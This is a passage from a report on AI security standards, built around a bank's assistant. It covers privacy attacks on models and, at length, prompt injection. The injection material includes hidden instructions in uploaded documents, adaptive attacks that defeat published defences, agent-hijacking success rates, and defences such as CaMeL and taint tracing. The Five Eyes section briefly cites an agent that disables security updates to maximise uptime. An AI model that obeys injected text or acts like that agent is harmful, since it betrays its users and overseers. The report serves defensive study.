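ISO and IEC appear not to have published ISO/IEC 27091 yet. The project began in 2023, and Germans could comment on the draft until 25 February 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27091* (2025). ISS's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC FDIS 27091* (2026), gives 13 July 2026 as the date when the final draft entered formal approval, and lists no later step. ISO/IEC 27090 took about seven months from that stage to publication. At the same pace, ISO/IEC 27091 would come out in February 2027.

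The draft of December 2025 had three main clauses, which ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091* outlines. The first applies ordinary risk management to privacy, in four steps that the bank could follow for its assistant:

1. **Identify.** Someone could test whether a leaked chat was in the fine-tuning data.
2. **Analyse.** The bank runs the attack itself and finds, say, 8% of members at a 1% FPR.
3. **Evaluate.** Because membership reveals that a customer had fallen behind on a loan, the bank decides that 8% is too high.
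4. **Treat.** It removes duplicate chats, trains for fewer passes and tests again.

The second clause describes attacks, including membership inference, extraction, inversion and misuse by insiders, whom ISO/IEC 27090 largely leaves out. The advice on controls, which ISO27001security calls "generic", includes limiting access, replacing names with pseudonyms, and filtering inputs and outputs. The third clause covers privacy engineering across the lifecycle, and an annex provides a template for describing a use of AI.

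ISO27001security also finds the draft academic and narrow. One of its examples is a person who withdraws consent after a company has trained a model on their data. The bank could delete that customer's chats from its records in minutes, but the assistant would still retain whatever it had learned from them, and retraining could cost far more than one customer's request seems to justify. Differential privacy would reduce the problem by limiting what the model learned from each chat.

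### ETSI's privacy report

ETSI's *Privacy aspects of AI/ML systems* (TR 104 225, 2024) is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. It describes four attacks: membership inference, reconstruction of training data, model extraction and *property inference*, in which an attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, for instance that most of the bank's chats came from customers in debt.

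ETSI points out that training a model on encrypted data hides the data from the computer doing the training, but does not guarantee anything about what the finished model's answers reveal. A supplier's claim of "encrypted training" therefore does not show that the model is protected against membership inference.

The report is less reliable on differential privacy. ETSI says a person is equally likely to suffer a privacy violation whether or not the training data includes their records, but the two probabilities can differ by a factor of e^ε, which is almost 3,000 when ε is 8. ETSI also presents differential privacy as a defence against the four attacks, but the method protects individual records. It is designed to let a model learn about the group, so it does little against property inference.

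Some of the references are wrong too. For Poplar, a protocol that finds the most common values in private data, ETSI cites a paper on an unrelated "Poplar optimization algorithm" for tasks such as image segmentation.

ETSI is more pessimistic about measures against overfitting than the 2026 review of LiRA. It calls such AI-specific remedies "very limited" in many settings, while the review found that they gave strong practical protection without reducing accuracy. The difference is probably due to the type of attacker considered. ETSI relies on a 2019 paper about collaborative learning, where participants can watch each other's updates during training, whereas a LiRA attacker sees only the finished model. Because the bank trains alone, the review is the better guide for it.

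ETSI ends with four recommendations: review how the algorithm transforms data, make it more transparent, test its effect on consumers and get a legal review. None involves measuring how much a model leaks.

### No test and no threshold

EN 304 223 comes closest to recommending a measurement. ETSI advises including inversion and membership inference in threat modelling, and in provision 5.2.5-4 it recommends that Developers check whether outputs let users "reverse engineer" non-public training data. This check covers extraction and inversion, but arguably not membership inference, because the attacker already has the record and reconstructs nothing. A Developer could therefore follow the recommendation in good faith without ever running the membership inference attack that would expose the bank's indebted customers.

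| Document | Leakage test | Value for ε | Maximum leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Recommended, with no method | None | None |
| TR 104 225, ETSI's privacy report | None | None | None |
| ISO/IEC 27091 | At most advice | At most advice | At most advice |

ETSI's companion guide to EN 304 223 gives only examples of measures, so any test in it would also be optional. A stricter document may follow, since in 2025 Cadzow listed a proposal to turn the privacy report into requirements.

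There are good reasons to leave the numbers to each organisation. An ε of 2 gives a different guarantee per chat than per customer, so a standard that specified only the number would mean little. The harm from an attack also varies. Nobody suffers if an attacker learns that a model was trained on a public encyclopedia page, but learning that someone's chat was in a set of debtors' chats reveals private information about that person. A strict limit could also make a model for a rare disease useless, because hospitals have so few records to train it on.

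A standard could still require each company to publish its own figures, as it could for security tests. The bank could state which attack it ran, what counted as one record, the TPR at a 1% FPR and, if it used differential privacy, its ε and δ. Leaving everything to the organisation is also harder to defend for privacy than for most security risks. EN 304 223 lets System Operators choose controls according to their own "corporate risk tolerance", but much of the harm falls on the people in the training data, who aren't asked what risk they would accept.

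### When a regulator considers a model anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so an owner can store and share a model trained on personal data much more freely if the model itself is anonymous. If it isn't, its parameter file may count as personal data, along with the chats.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in its *Opinion 28/2024* of December 2024 that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. It asked authorities to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through queries, is insignificant. Authorities have to consider every means of getting the data that the model's owner or someone else is reasonably likely to use.

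Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a more permissive view that July, arguing in a discussion paper that a large language model does not store personal data because its parameters hold only fragments of words and the relations between them. The extraction results make that hard to accept as a general rule. A model that can reproduce a whole book could presumably reproduce a paragraph about a person if the paragraph appeared often enough in its training data. The experiments by Hayes and colleagues and by Banaei and colleagues give Hamburg's position more support for text that appears only once.

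The Board also set no ε or maximum TPR, but it expects the owner to document the model's design and its resistance to attacks, including membership inference, extraction and inversion. The bank would therefore need the test results that EN 304 223 only recommends. Without them, an authority could treat the model as personal data.

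## Prompt injection, an attack without a reliable fix

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker tells the assistant what to do. This is more direct than a privacy attack, which requires patience and statistics to reveal something about one of the bank's customers.

In December 2023, a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website got the dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a new car for one dollar. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) cites the episode as an example of reputational damage. The dealer didn't lose a car, because the chatbot could only exchange messages. If the chatbot had been connected to an ordering system, the same conversation might have cost the dealer money.

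### The NCSC's argument

On 8 December 2025, the day ETSI adopted EN 304 223, the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and compares it with SQL injection, an older attack that most security staff know well.

Programs query databases in languages such as SQL. Suppose the bank's website looks up customers by surname, and its program builds each query by pasting the visitor's exact text into a line of SQL. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types SQL commands instead of a surname, and the database may run them and return every customer's record.

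Programmers fix it with *parameterised queries*. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately. The command is already set, so the database treats anything in the blank as a name to look for, even if the text is valid SQL.

A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and processes both only by predicting the next token. Developers can train the model to prioritize their instructions, mark which parts of the text are data, or screen the text for attacks. David C sees all three as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't inherently make one.

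A *confused deputy* is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so an organisation can make an attack less likely and less harmful but cannot remove the risk. If it can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

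Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protection. Defaults improved only after a decade of breaches. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies now build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

### Does the argument rule out a fix?

The NCSC's argument shows that the fix for SQL injection is not available for today's language models, but it leaves open whether another fix is possible. David C mostly allows for this, writing that the problem "may never" go away completely.

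A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, but it could in principle learn one. It learns to tell French from German almost perfectly, and that distinction isn't built in either. The difference is that attackers search for text that will make a model confuse data with instructions, while nobody puts similar effort into making it confuse French with German. A learned distinction can therefore hold for nearly all ordinary text and still fail on a passage that an attacker has found.

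Developers might also build future models with separate channels for instructions and data. That would help, but the assistant would still have to understand a letter and let the contents affect what it does next, whereas a database only has to compare one surname with others. If a customer uploads a letter and asks the assistant to deal with it, the requests in the letter are partly instructions.

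*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks to test defences, includes banking tasks run on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the model, 13.9% when the user specified the task fully, and 23.2% for tasks in between. A bank can therefore reduce its risk by having customers choose a specific task, though this makes the assistant less flexible.

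Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees while they depend on the current class of language models. They point out that researchers have worked on adversarial examples in image recognition for more than a decade without solving the problem. That record is a good reason not to plan around a breakthrough, though it does not prove that one is impossible.

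A bank choosing a design now would make the same decision whether a reliable fix for prompt injection is impossible or has not been found yet. The difference matters more to a standards committee, because a standard that treated the problem as permanent would need rewriting if someone solved it.

### Twelve published defences

The best evidence that existing defences fail came two months before the NCSC's article, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some target prompt injection, and others target *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model.

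The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences. The designers had typically tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against generic automated attacks given little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, repeatedly running an attack, scoring the result and revising the attack. They automated this process in several ways, including with a language model that suggested revisions, and also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

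| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% |
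| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. A bank that relied on those figures would have badly underestimated its risk.

The tests gave the attacker some generous advantages. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, and their automated attack could see each detector's confidence score, which a fraudster attacking the bank would not. But the people in the competition, with only limited information and feedback, still beat every defence they faced. On a subset of scenarios used to compare the two, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants, taken together, every time.

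Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unskilled attackers, since they are easy to add. But detectors can also make a model less useful. In *AutoDojo*, the detector PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a strong recent model, but cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than fixed attacks did with no detector.

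Instructions in the system prompt seem to offer even less protection. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates that adding a warning to the prompt reduced an attacker's chance of succeeding within ten attempts from 99.8% to 99.5%. The model in that experiment was very small, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how a commercial assistant would perform.

### Attack success rates in 2026

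Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures for its Claude models, many from tests that use tools or benchmarks made by the security company Gray Swan.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Coding | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Coding | 100 | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
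| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports attack success rates as high as 92% for competing models of late 2025. VentureBeat reported the results for Opus 4.6. Extra safeguards around that model lowered the success rate for an attacker with 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. VentureBeat also reported that safeguards cut the attack success rate in coding to 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

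The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the last row of the table. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, but the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% (the usual 95% upper limit, 3 divided by 129), even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try. Real attackers will also look for scenarios that the testers left out.

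Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some cases. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection.

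Rates from different tests are hard to compare. No attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in coding tasks, while 7% of single attempts succeeded against the later Opus 4.8. The difference is probably due to a better attacker, though the newer model may have been much weaker. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found that an average of 19.6% of attack runs compromised the agent across a mix of older and newer models.

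#### A swarm of attacking agents

By autumn 2026, attacks that people had devised in a public Gray Swan competition worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding recent test of whether this meant that developers had solved the problem.

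They built 100 scenarios in which a model uses software tools to carry out a user's request, such as booking a tutoring session, and an attacker can add text to the last result the tools return. The attack succeeds if the model then performs a specific unrelated action, such as logging someone's blood pressure, with almost exactly the details the attacker chose.

The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that worked in teams of two, shared notes and could see which attempts had come closest. Each agent had up to 20 attempts, for a maximum of 320 per scenario. The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios each model resisted when Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker, powered the agents.

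| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 1 |

The last three are open-weight models, which a bank might download to run on its own machines. In this test they had almost no resistance.

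Two features of the experiment probably make the risk look higher than it would be in a finished product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google puts around its Gemini models, and they chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals. A model that logs a false blood pressure reading might still refuse to send money to a stranger. They chose harmless goals to measure whether a model keeps to its user's instructions, not whether it recognises harm. They also point out that a series of harmless steps can add up to an attack, as when ransomware lists, encrypts and deletes files.

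In a smaller test with the surrounding defences on, a weaker attacker still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with only 25 attempts per scenario.

The attacker's ability made a large difference. When Gemini 3.8 Flash powered the attacking agents, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, the copy did so in 87 scenarios. A bank's assistant can therefore become less secure without being changed, because attackers get access to better models, and a test result from January may overstate its security by June.

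### The arithmetic of repetition

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes an attack success rate of 1%, against an attacker that adapts and combines known techniques, as a meaningful risk. A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

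1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table shows the formula alongside the measured results for Opus 4.5. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also cites these results, for the version of the model that reasons before answering.

| Attempts | Formula, 1% per attempt | Formula, 4.7% per attempt | Measured, Opus 4.5 |
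|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The measured rate after 100 attempts is only coincidentally close to the formula's result for 1%. At 4.7% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would almost always include at least one success. The measured rate was lower because the attempts were not independent. Attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and may never succeed in others.

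Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never works in the other nine. Its average success rate is 1%, and an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each scenario will succeed in about 10% of them. If the attack instead worked 1% of the time in every scenario, the average would be the same, but 100 attempts at each would succeed in about 63% of them. If a developer publishes only the average for a single attempt, a buyer cannot tell which result to expect from persistent attackers.

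Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. Suppose a fraudster sends thousands of the bank's customers a fake bill containing hidden instructions, and 1,000 of them upload it to the assistant. If each upload has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 10, whether or not the attempts are independent. The bank can't prevent this by limiting how often each customer uses the assistant, because each customer uploads only one bill.

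### Limiting what the system can do

If a model will sometimes follow an attacker's text, the bank can design its system to limit the harm. David C recommends concentrating on deterministic safeguards and passes on a rule from a discussion between programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's letter should then be able to do only the little that the bank would let the stranger do.

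Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base six designs on a similar principle: untrusted text must not be able to trigger any harmful action once a model has read it.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger the wrong action from the list | Requests nobody foresaw fail |
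| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the content of a planned action | Later steps can't depend on earlier findings |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Change the answer about one document | The task must split into simple questions |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools, and another reads the untrusted text | Corrupt the text that the second model extracts | The first model handles text it can't see |
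| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which ordinary software then runs | Corrupt the values that the program handles | The whole task must fit into a program |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step | The reply can't draw on the message's details |

Context-minimisation would have suited the car dealer. The chatbot could turn a customer's message into a database query for current offers. The system would then delete the message, and the model would write its reply from the offers alone. Any attempt to negotiate an absurd discount would be deleted before the model quoted a price.

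Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also analyze a furniture shop's customer-service chatbot, which closely resembles the bank's assistant. They consider putting a second model in front of it to reject questions on other topics. An attacker could get past this by combining a relevant question with an irrelevant one, because the second model accepts or rejects the whole message. An approved list of requests would be stricter, but would also turn away honest customers with unusual questions. The shop can prevent one customer from reaching another's orders by restricting each session to the data of the person who logged in. The bank could do the same, and this restriction would hold whatever the model did.

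### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is the best-known example of the code-then-execute design. Suppose the bank's assistant can make payments, and a customer uploads an electricity bill and asks the assistant to pay it.

1. A *privileged* model reads only the customer's request and writes a short program: find the amount and account number in the bill, then pay that amount into that account.
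2. Ordinary software runs the program. It gives the bill to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and can only return the amount and account number.
3. The software stores these two values and passes them to the payment system. The privileged model never sees them, so nothing in the bill can give it new instructions.
4. CaMeL also records where each value came from, so the bank can add a rule against paying an account number from an uploaded document unless the customer confirms it.

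Hidden text in the bill can't make the assistant look up the customer's other accounts or send a second payment, because neither step is in the program. This holds even if the hidden text fully controls the quarantined model's output. But the text can still change the amount or the account number, which is enough for fraud, so the rule in step 4 and a cap on payments have to guard against this.

The guarantee also depends on knowing what to do before reading the document. If the customer asks the assistant to read a letter from the tax office and do whatever is necessary, the privileged model can't write the program in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar limitation for an assistant that answers questions from a database. If the model has no access to the results of its queries, it can't check whether they answer the question.

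Asking the customer to confirm each action avoids some of these limits. It works reasonably well when the action is rare and easy to understand, like a single payment. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even an attentive user can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

Their paper describes the drawbacks of each design but doesn't measure them, so a bank would have to measure how many customer requests its assistant could no longer handle. For a narrow task such as quoting interest rates, the loss of function should be small. It is largest for general-purpose agents, whose main attraction is that nobody has to plan their work in advance.

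### What EN 304 223 requires

ETSI EN 304 223 mentions indirect prompt injection only in its introduction. The term does not appear in the standard's definitions or in any of its 72 provisions, including the examples in the provision on threat modelling. ISO/IEC 27090 has an entry on prompt injection, but only as guidance.

Several general provisions still apply. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs", a definition broad enough to include prompt injection.

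| Provision | Force | Effect on prompt injection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2: withstand adversarial attacks | Shall | Covers the attack by definition | No acceptable success rate |
| 5.1.2-6: grant only necessary permissions | Shall | Limits the harm | A useful function may need a dangerous permission |
| 5.1.3-2: pass on unresolved threats | Shall | Warns the bank and its customers | Customers can't make the assistant safer |
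| 5.2.1-4.1: check and sanitise data and inputs | Shall | May catch crude attacks | Applies "when designing the model" and when revising it |
| 5.2.2-2: control attacks through an API | Shall | Slows repeated attempts | Doesn't stop text hidden in documents |
| 5.2.5-4.1: check outputs for "unintended influence over the system" | Should | Closest to a test for prompt injection | Only a recommendation |
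| 5.4.2-1: log system and user actions | Shall | Helps to reconstruct an attack | Analysing the logs is only a recommendation |

The wording on input checks is a weakness. Customers upload letters while the assistant is in use, long after the model was designed. An auditor could reasonably apply the provision to those letters, but a bank could just as reasonably object that the text doesn't mention them.

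David C describes the NCSC's advice as "aligned to" TS 104 223, the earlier version of EN 304 223. The advice has four headings and no provision numbers, so a company has to work out for itself which provisions the advice matches.

- **Awareness.** Developers should know that the attack exists, and whoever owns the risk should know that no product can remove it. This fits Principle 1, on staff training.
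- **Secure design.** Deterministic safeguards should limit what the system can do. The closest match is provision 5.1.2-6, on permissions.
- **Make it harder.** Marking untrusted text can reduce the chance of success. Blocking known phrases is a poor method, because an attacker can always reword the attack. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 is the nearest equivalent.
- **Monitor.** Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal one at an early stage. This fits Principle 12, on monitoring.

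The NCSC asks for more than ETSI on two points. It asks for deterministic safeguards, which no ETSI provision requires. ETSI requires logs of actions, whereas David C suggests that organisations may need to keep the model's full input and output. On both points, the NCSC's advice is closer to DSIT's draft of May 2024 than to the ETSI standard it cites.

### Conformity when the attack still works

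Suppose the bank follows every requirement in EN 304 223, and hidden text in a letter still takes over the assistant once in 1,000 attempts. A strict auditor could say that the bank does not conform, because provision 5.1.2-2 requires the system to withstand adversarial attacks and this one succeeded. On that reading, probably no assistant built on a language model conforms. Any company that claimed conformity would mislead customers who took the claim to mean that its assistant was safe.

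A more lenient auditor could treat conformity as evidence of how the bank manages a risk it can't remove. A building that meets fire regulations can still catch fire, but the people inside have alarms and exits. Likewise, the bank has restricted the assistant's permissions, kept logs, prepared a recovery plan and warned its customers. ETSI's statement that some risk will remain supports this reading.

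The lenient reading is better, but it justifies confidence only if a successful attack can do little damage, and EN 304 223 does not ensure that. A bank assistant that only quotes interest rates and one that pays bills can both satisfy the provision on permissions, because paying bills requires permission to make payments. A successful injection makes the first assistant quote a wrong rate and the second send money to a fraudster.

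An auditor could distinguish the two by assuming the model will do whatever an attacker wants, then listing what its permissions allow. David C suggests that designers do much the same exercise by picturing an attacker with direct access to the system's tools. The exercise doesn't require an agreed success rate for attacks, and its result remains valid if attacks improve. The second bank could still do well if ordinary software capped each payment and allowed payments only to accounts the customer had saved earlier.

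Some companies won't be able to make the worst case tolerable in this way. They can still decide not to use a language model for the task, and they can record that decision in the assessment under provision 5.1.2-1.

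## Security guidance for AI agents

Deciding against using a language model is harder when the model can do a whole job instead of only producing text about it. Anyone who gets an AI agent to follow their instructions can also use its software tools. As of June 2026, ETSI's committee still listed no document devoted to agents. The most detailed official advice comes from Singapore and from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. NIST has tested how easily attackers can take over agents and plans two sets of controls for agents.

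### How often attackers can hijack an agent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls indirect prompt injection against an agent *agent hijacking*. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, CAISI tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to the attack. The agent worked in simulated settings for office work, travel, team chat and banking. In each scenario, a user gave it a task, and it came across data in which an attacker had hidden a second task.

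The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had held back, where the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system a bank has built around its model.

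That model is long out of date, and newer ones resist attacks much better. But the gap between old and new attacks has persisted, and Nasr and colleagues later found it again when they attacked 12 published defences.

An average success rate can also hide which attacks matter. CAISI measured five hidden tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. On average, the agent carried out the attacker's task 57% of the time, and 80% when the attacker could try 25 times. File theft succeeded less often than most tasks but would do far more damage than a stray email. It was easy to get the agent to download and run a malicious program, which is also a serious attack. A bank should therefore ask its supplier for results by task, starting with the tasks that could cost customers money.

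In a later public competition hosted by Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Because the average model faced about 19,000 attempts, the differences between models are more useful to a buyer than the fact that every model failed at least once. Some models were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on a resistant model often worked on less resistant ones too, but not the other way around. A bank that picks a less resistant model is therefore exposed to attacks that people developed against much more resistant ones.

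### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST has planned five control overlays. Two are for agents, one covering single-agent systems and the other multi-agent systems. Their working titles have referred to "SI Agent Systems" since the renaming in October 2026.

A single agent and a group of agents need different controls. A bank with one agent can list the agent's tools and decide what each may do. If one agent reads letters and a second makes payments, the bank also has to decide how far the second should rely on the first agent's output.

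NIST published a concept paper for the project in August 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which would suit the bank's fraud screen. In late October 2026 that was still the only overlay with a downloadable outline. US federal agencies already use the underlying catalogue, so they could adopt an agent overlay without learning a new framework. Until an agent overlay exists, they have to work out which of the general controls suit an agent.

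### Singapore's addendum

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) took comments on a draft of its addendum on agents from October to December 2025 and published the final version on 17 June 2026. System owners are meant to read it alongside the agency's 2024 Guidelines and Companion Guide.

The CSA grades autonomy from 0 to 3, with 3 the highest. The bank could place its own systems roughly like this:

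| Level | Example at the bank |
|---|---|
| 0 | A model answers one question and does nothing else |
| 1 | A model always looks up the interest rate first and then writes a reply |
| 2 | A model decides, at one fixed point, whether to look up an account or call a member of staff |
| 3 | An agent receives the instruction "resolve this complaint" and chooses its own steps |

The CSA ties risks to an agent's capabilities as well as its autonomy, because a level 3 agent that can only read public web pages may do less harm than a level 1 system that sends payments. If an agent can read uploaded documents, someone can hide instructions in them. If it keeps a memory between sessions, someone can plant a false fact that affects its work for weeks. If it can send email, it can leak what it has read.

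After assessing the risks, the system owner chooses controls for each phase of the lifecycle. A bank with a complaints agent might map the agent's tools during planning, test it before launch with letters containing malicious instructions, and log every tool call in operation. When the bank retires the agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials, which are easy to forget because there is no departing employee to prompt the cancellation.

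### Following a tainted document

*Taint tracing* starts with a map of how data moves through the system. The system owner marks every input from an untrusted source as tainted, along with everything that depends on it. The owner needs a control wherever a tainted path reaches an action that could do harm.

The CSA's examples include coding assistants, fraud detection and automated client onboarding. For onboarding, a bank might use three agents to process a company's application for an account.

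| Step | What it depends on | What a dishonest applicant could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The applicant uploads a registration certificate | An outside document | Hide instructions in the text |
| 2. The first agent extracts the owners' names | The certificate | Make the agent write down a different name |
| 3. The second agent looks for the names on a sanctions list | The extracted names and a trusted list | Make the search miss a sanctioned owner |
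| 4. The third agent writes a risk rating | The certificate and the search result | Obtain a rating of "low risk" |
| 5. The system opens the account | The rating | Get an account under false pretences |

Every step is tainted. The third is the easiest to overlook because the sanctions list itself is reliable, but searching it for the wrong name returns correct information about the wrong person.

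The first harmful action is step 5, so the bank could require an employee's approval just before it. The employee would have to compare the owners listed on the original certificate with the names the agents searched for. Reading the agents' summary would be of little use because it is also tainted.

The bank could also break the tainted path earlier. The first agent would extract only the company's registration number, and ordinary software would check that the number had the right length and contained nothing else, since a short number has no room for hidden instructions. The software would then fetch the owners' names from the official company register, so the third agent would never receive the certificate. An applicant could still give another company's number, so someone would have to confirm that the applicant represents the company, but that is much narrower than checking whether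 a document has corrupted three agents.

Taint spreads quickly, which limits the method. An agent that answers emails will read a stranger's text within minutes of starting, and everything it does after that is tainted. Once every path on the map is tainted, the map no longer helps the owner decide where to require approval, so the owner has to rank the actions by how much harm they could do. In its reply to the consultation, the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG, 2026) welcomed taint tracing but asked for more guidance on it. CaMeL does a similar kind of tracing while a program is running, but it tracks each value separately, so one untrusted email doesn't taint the whole session.

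#### Different autonomy for different actions

Singapore also has a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which includes a case study on how much autonomy to give an agent. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes the case, in which Dayos, an automation company, built an agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos rates each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human oversight is feasible. The agent has more autonomy for some types of request than for others.

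This is more flexible than giving the whole system one level, but the ratings are easy to get wrong. Dayos puts password resets in its lowest tier because it considers them low in severity and fully reversible. The agent does them alone, and the company audits them biweekly. But reversing a reset doesn't undo what an impostor did with the account in the meantime. At a bank, resets would probably belong in a higher tier.

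### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. This voluntary guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry. It sorts the risks into five classes.

| Risk | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings |
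| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions once, at start-up, and never again | A support agent keeps using an old authorisation after an attacker compromises one of its components |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates |
| Structure | A fault spreads between agents that depend on each other | Agents accept one another's invented facts as true |
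| Accountability | Nobody can tell which part of the system caused an action | Several agents share in approving a wrong payment |

The classes overlap, and the agencies' procurement example shows how one leads to another. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save trouble, it gives the agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at launch. Other agents gradually start to rely on the procurement agent's output.

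An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits the agent's access. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, because each action appears in the logs under the name of a trusted agent.

Several of the agencies' recommendations would interrupt this attack at different points. The organisation could have one agent read invoices and another make payments, so an attacker who compromised a tool used by the first agent would only be able to read. Checking permissions afresh for each payment would remove the old blanket authorisation, and a human would have to approve any payment that was large or hard to reverse. The agencies add that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. An agent that could make that decision could exempt its own actions from approval.

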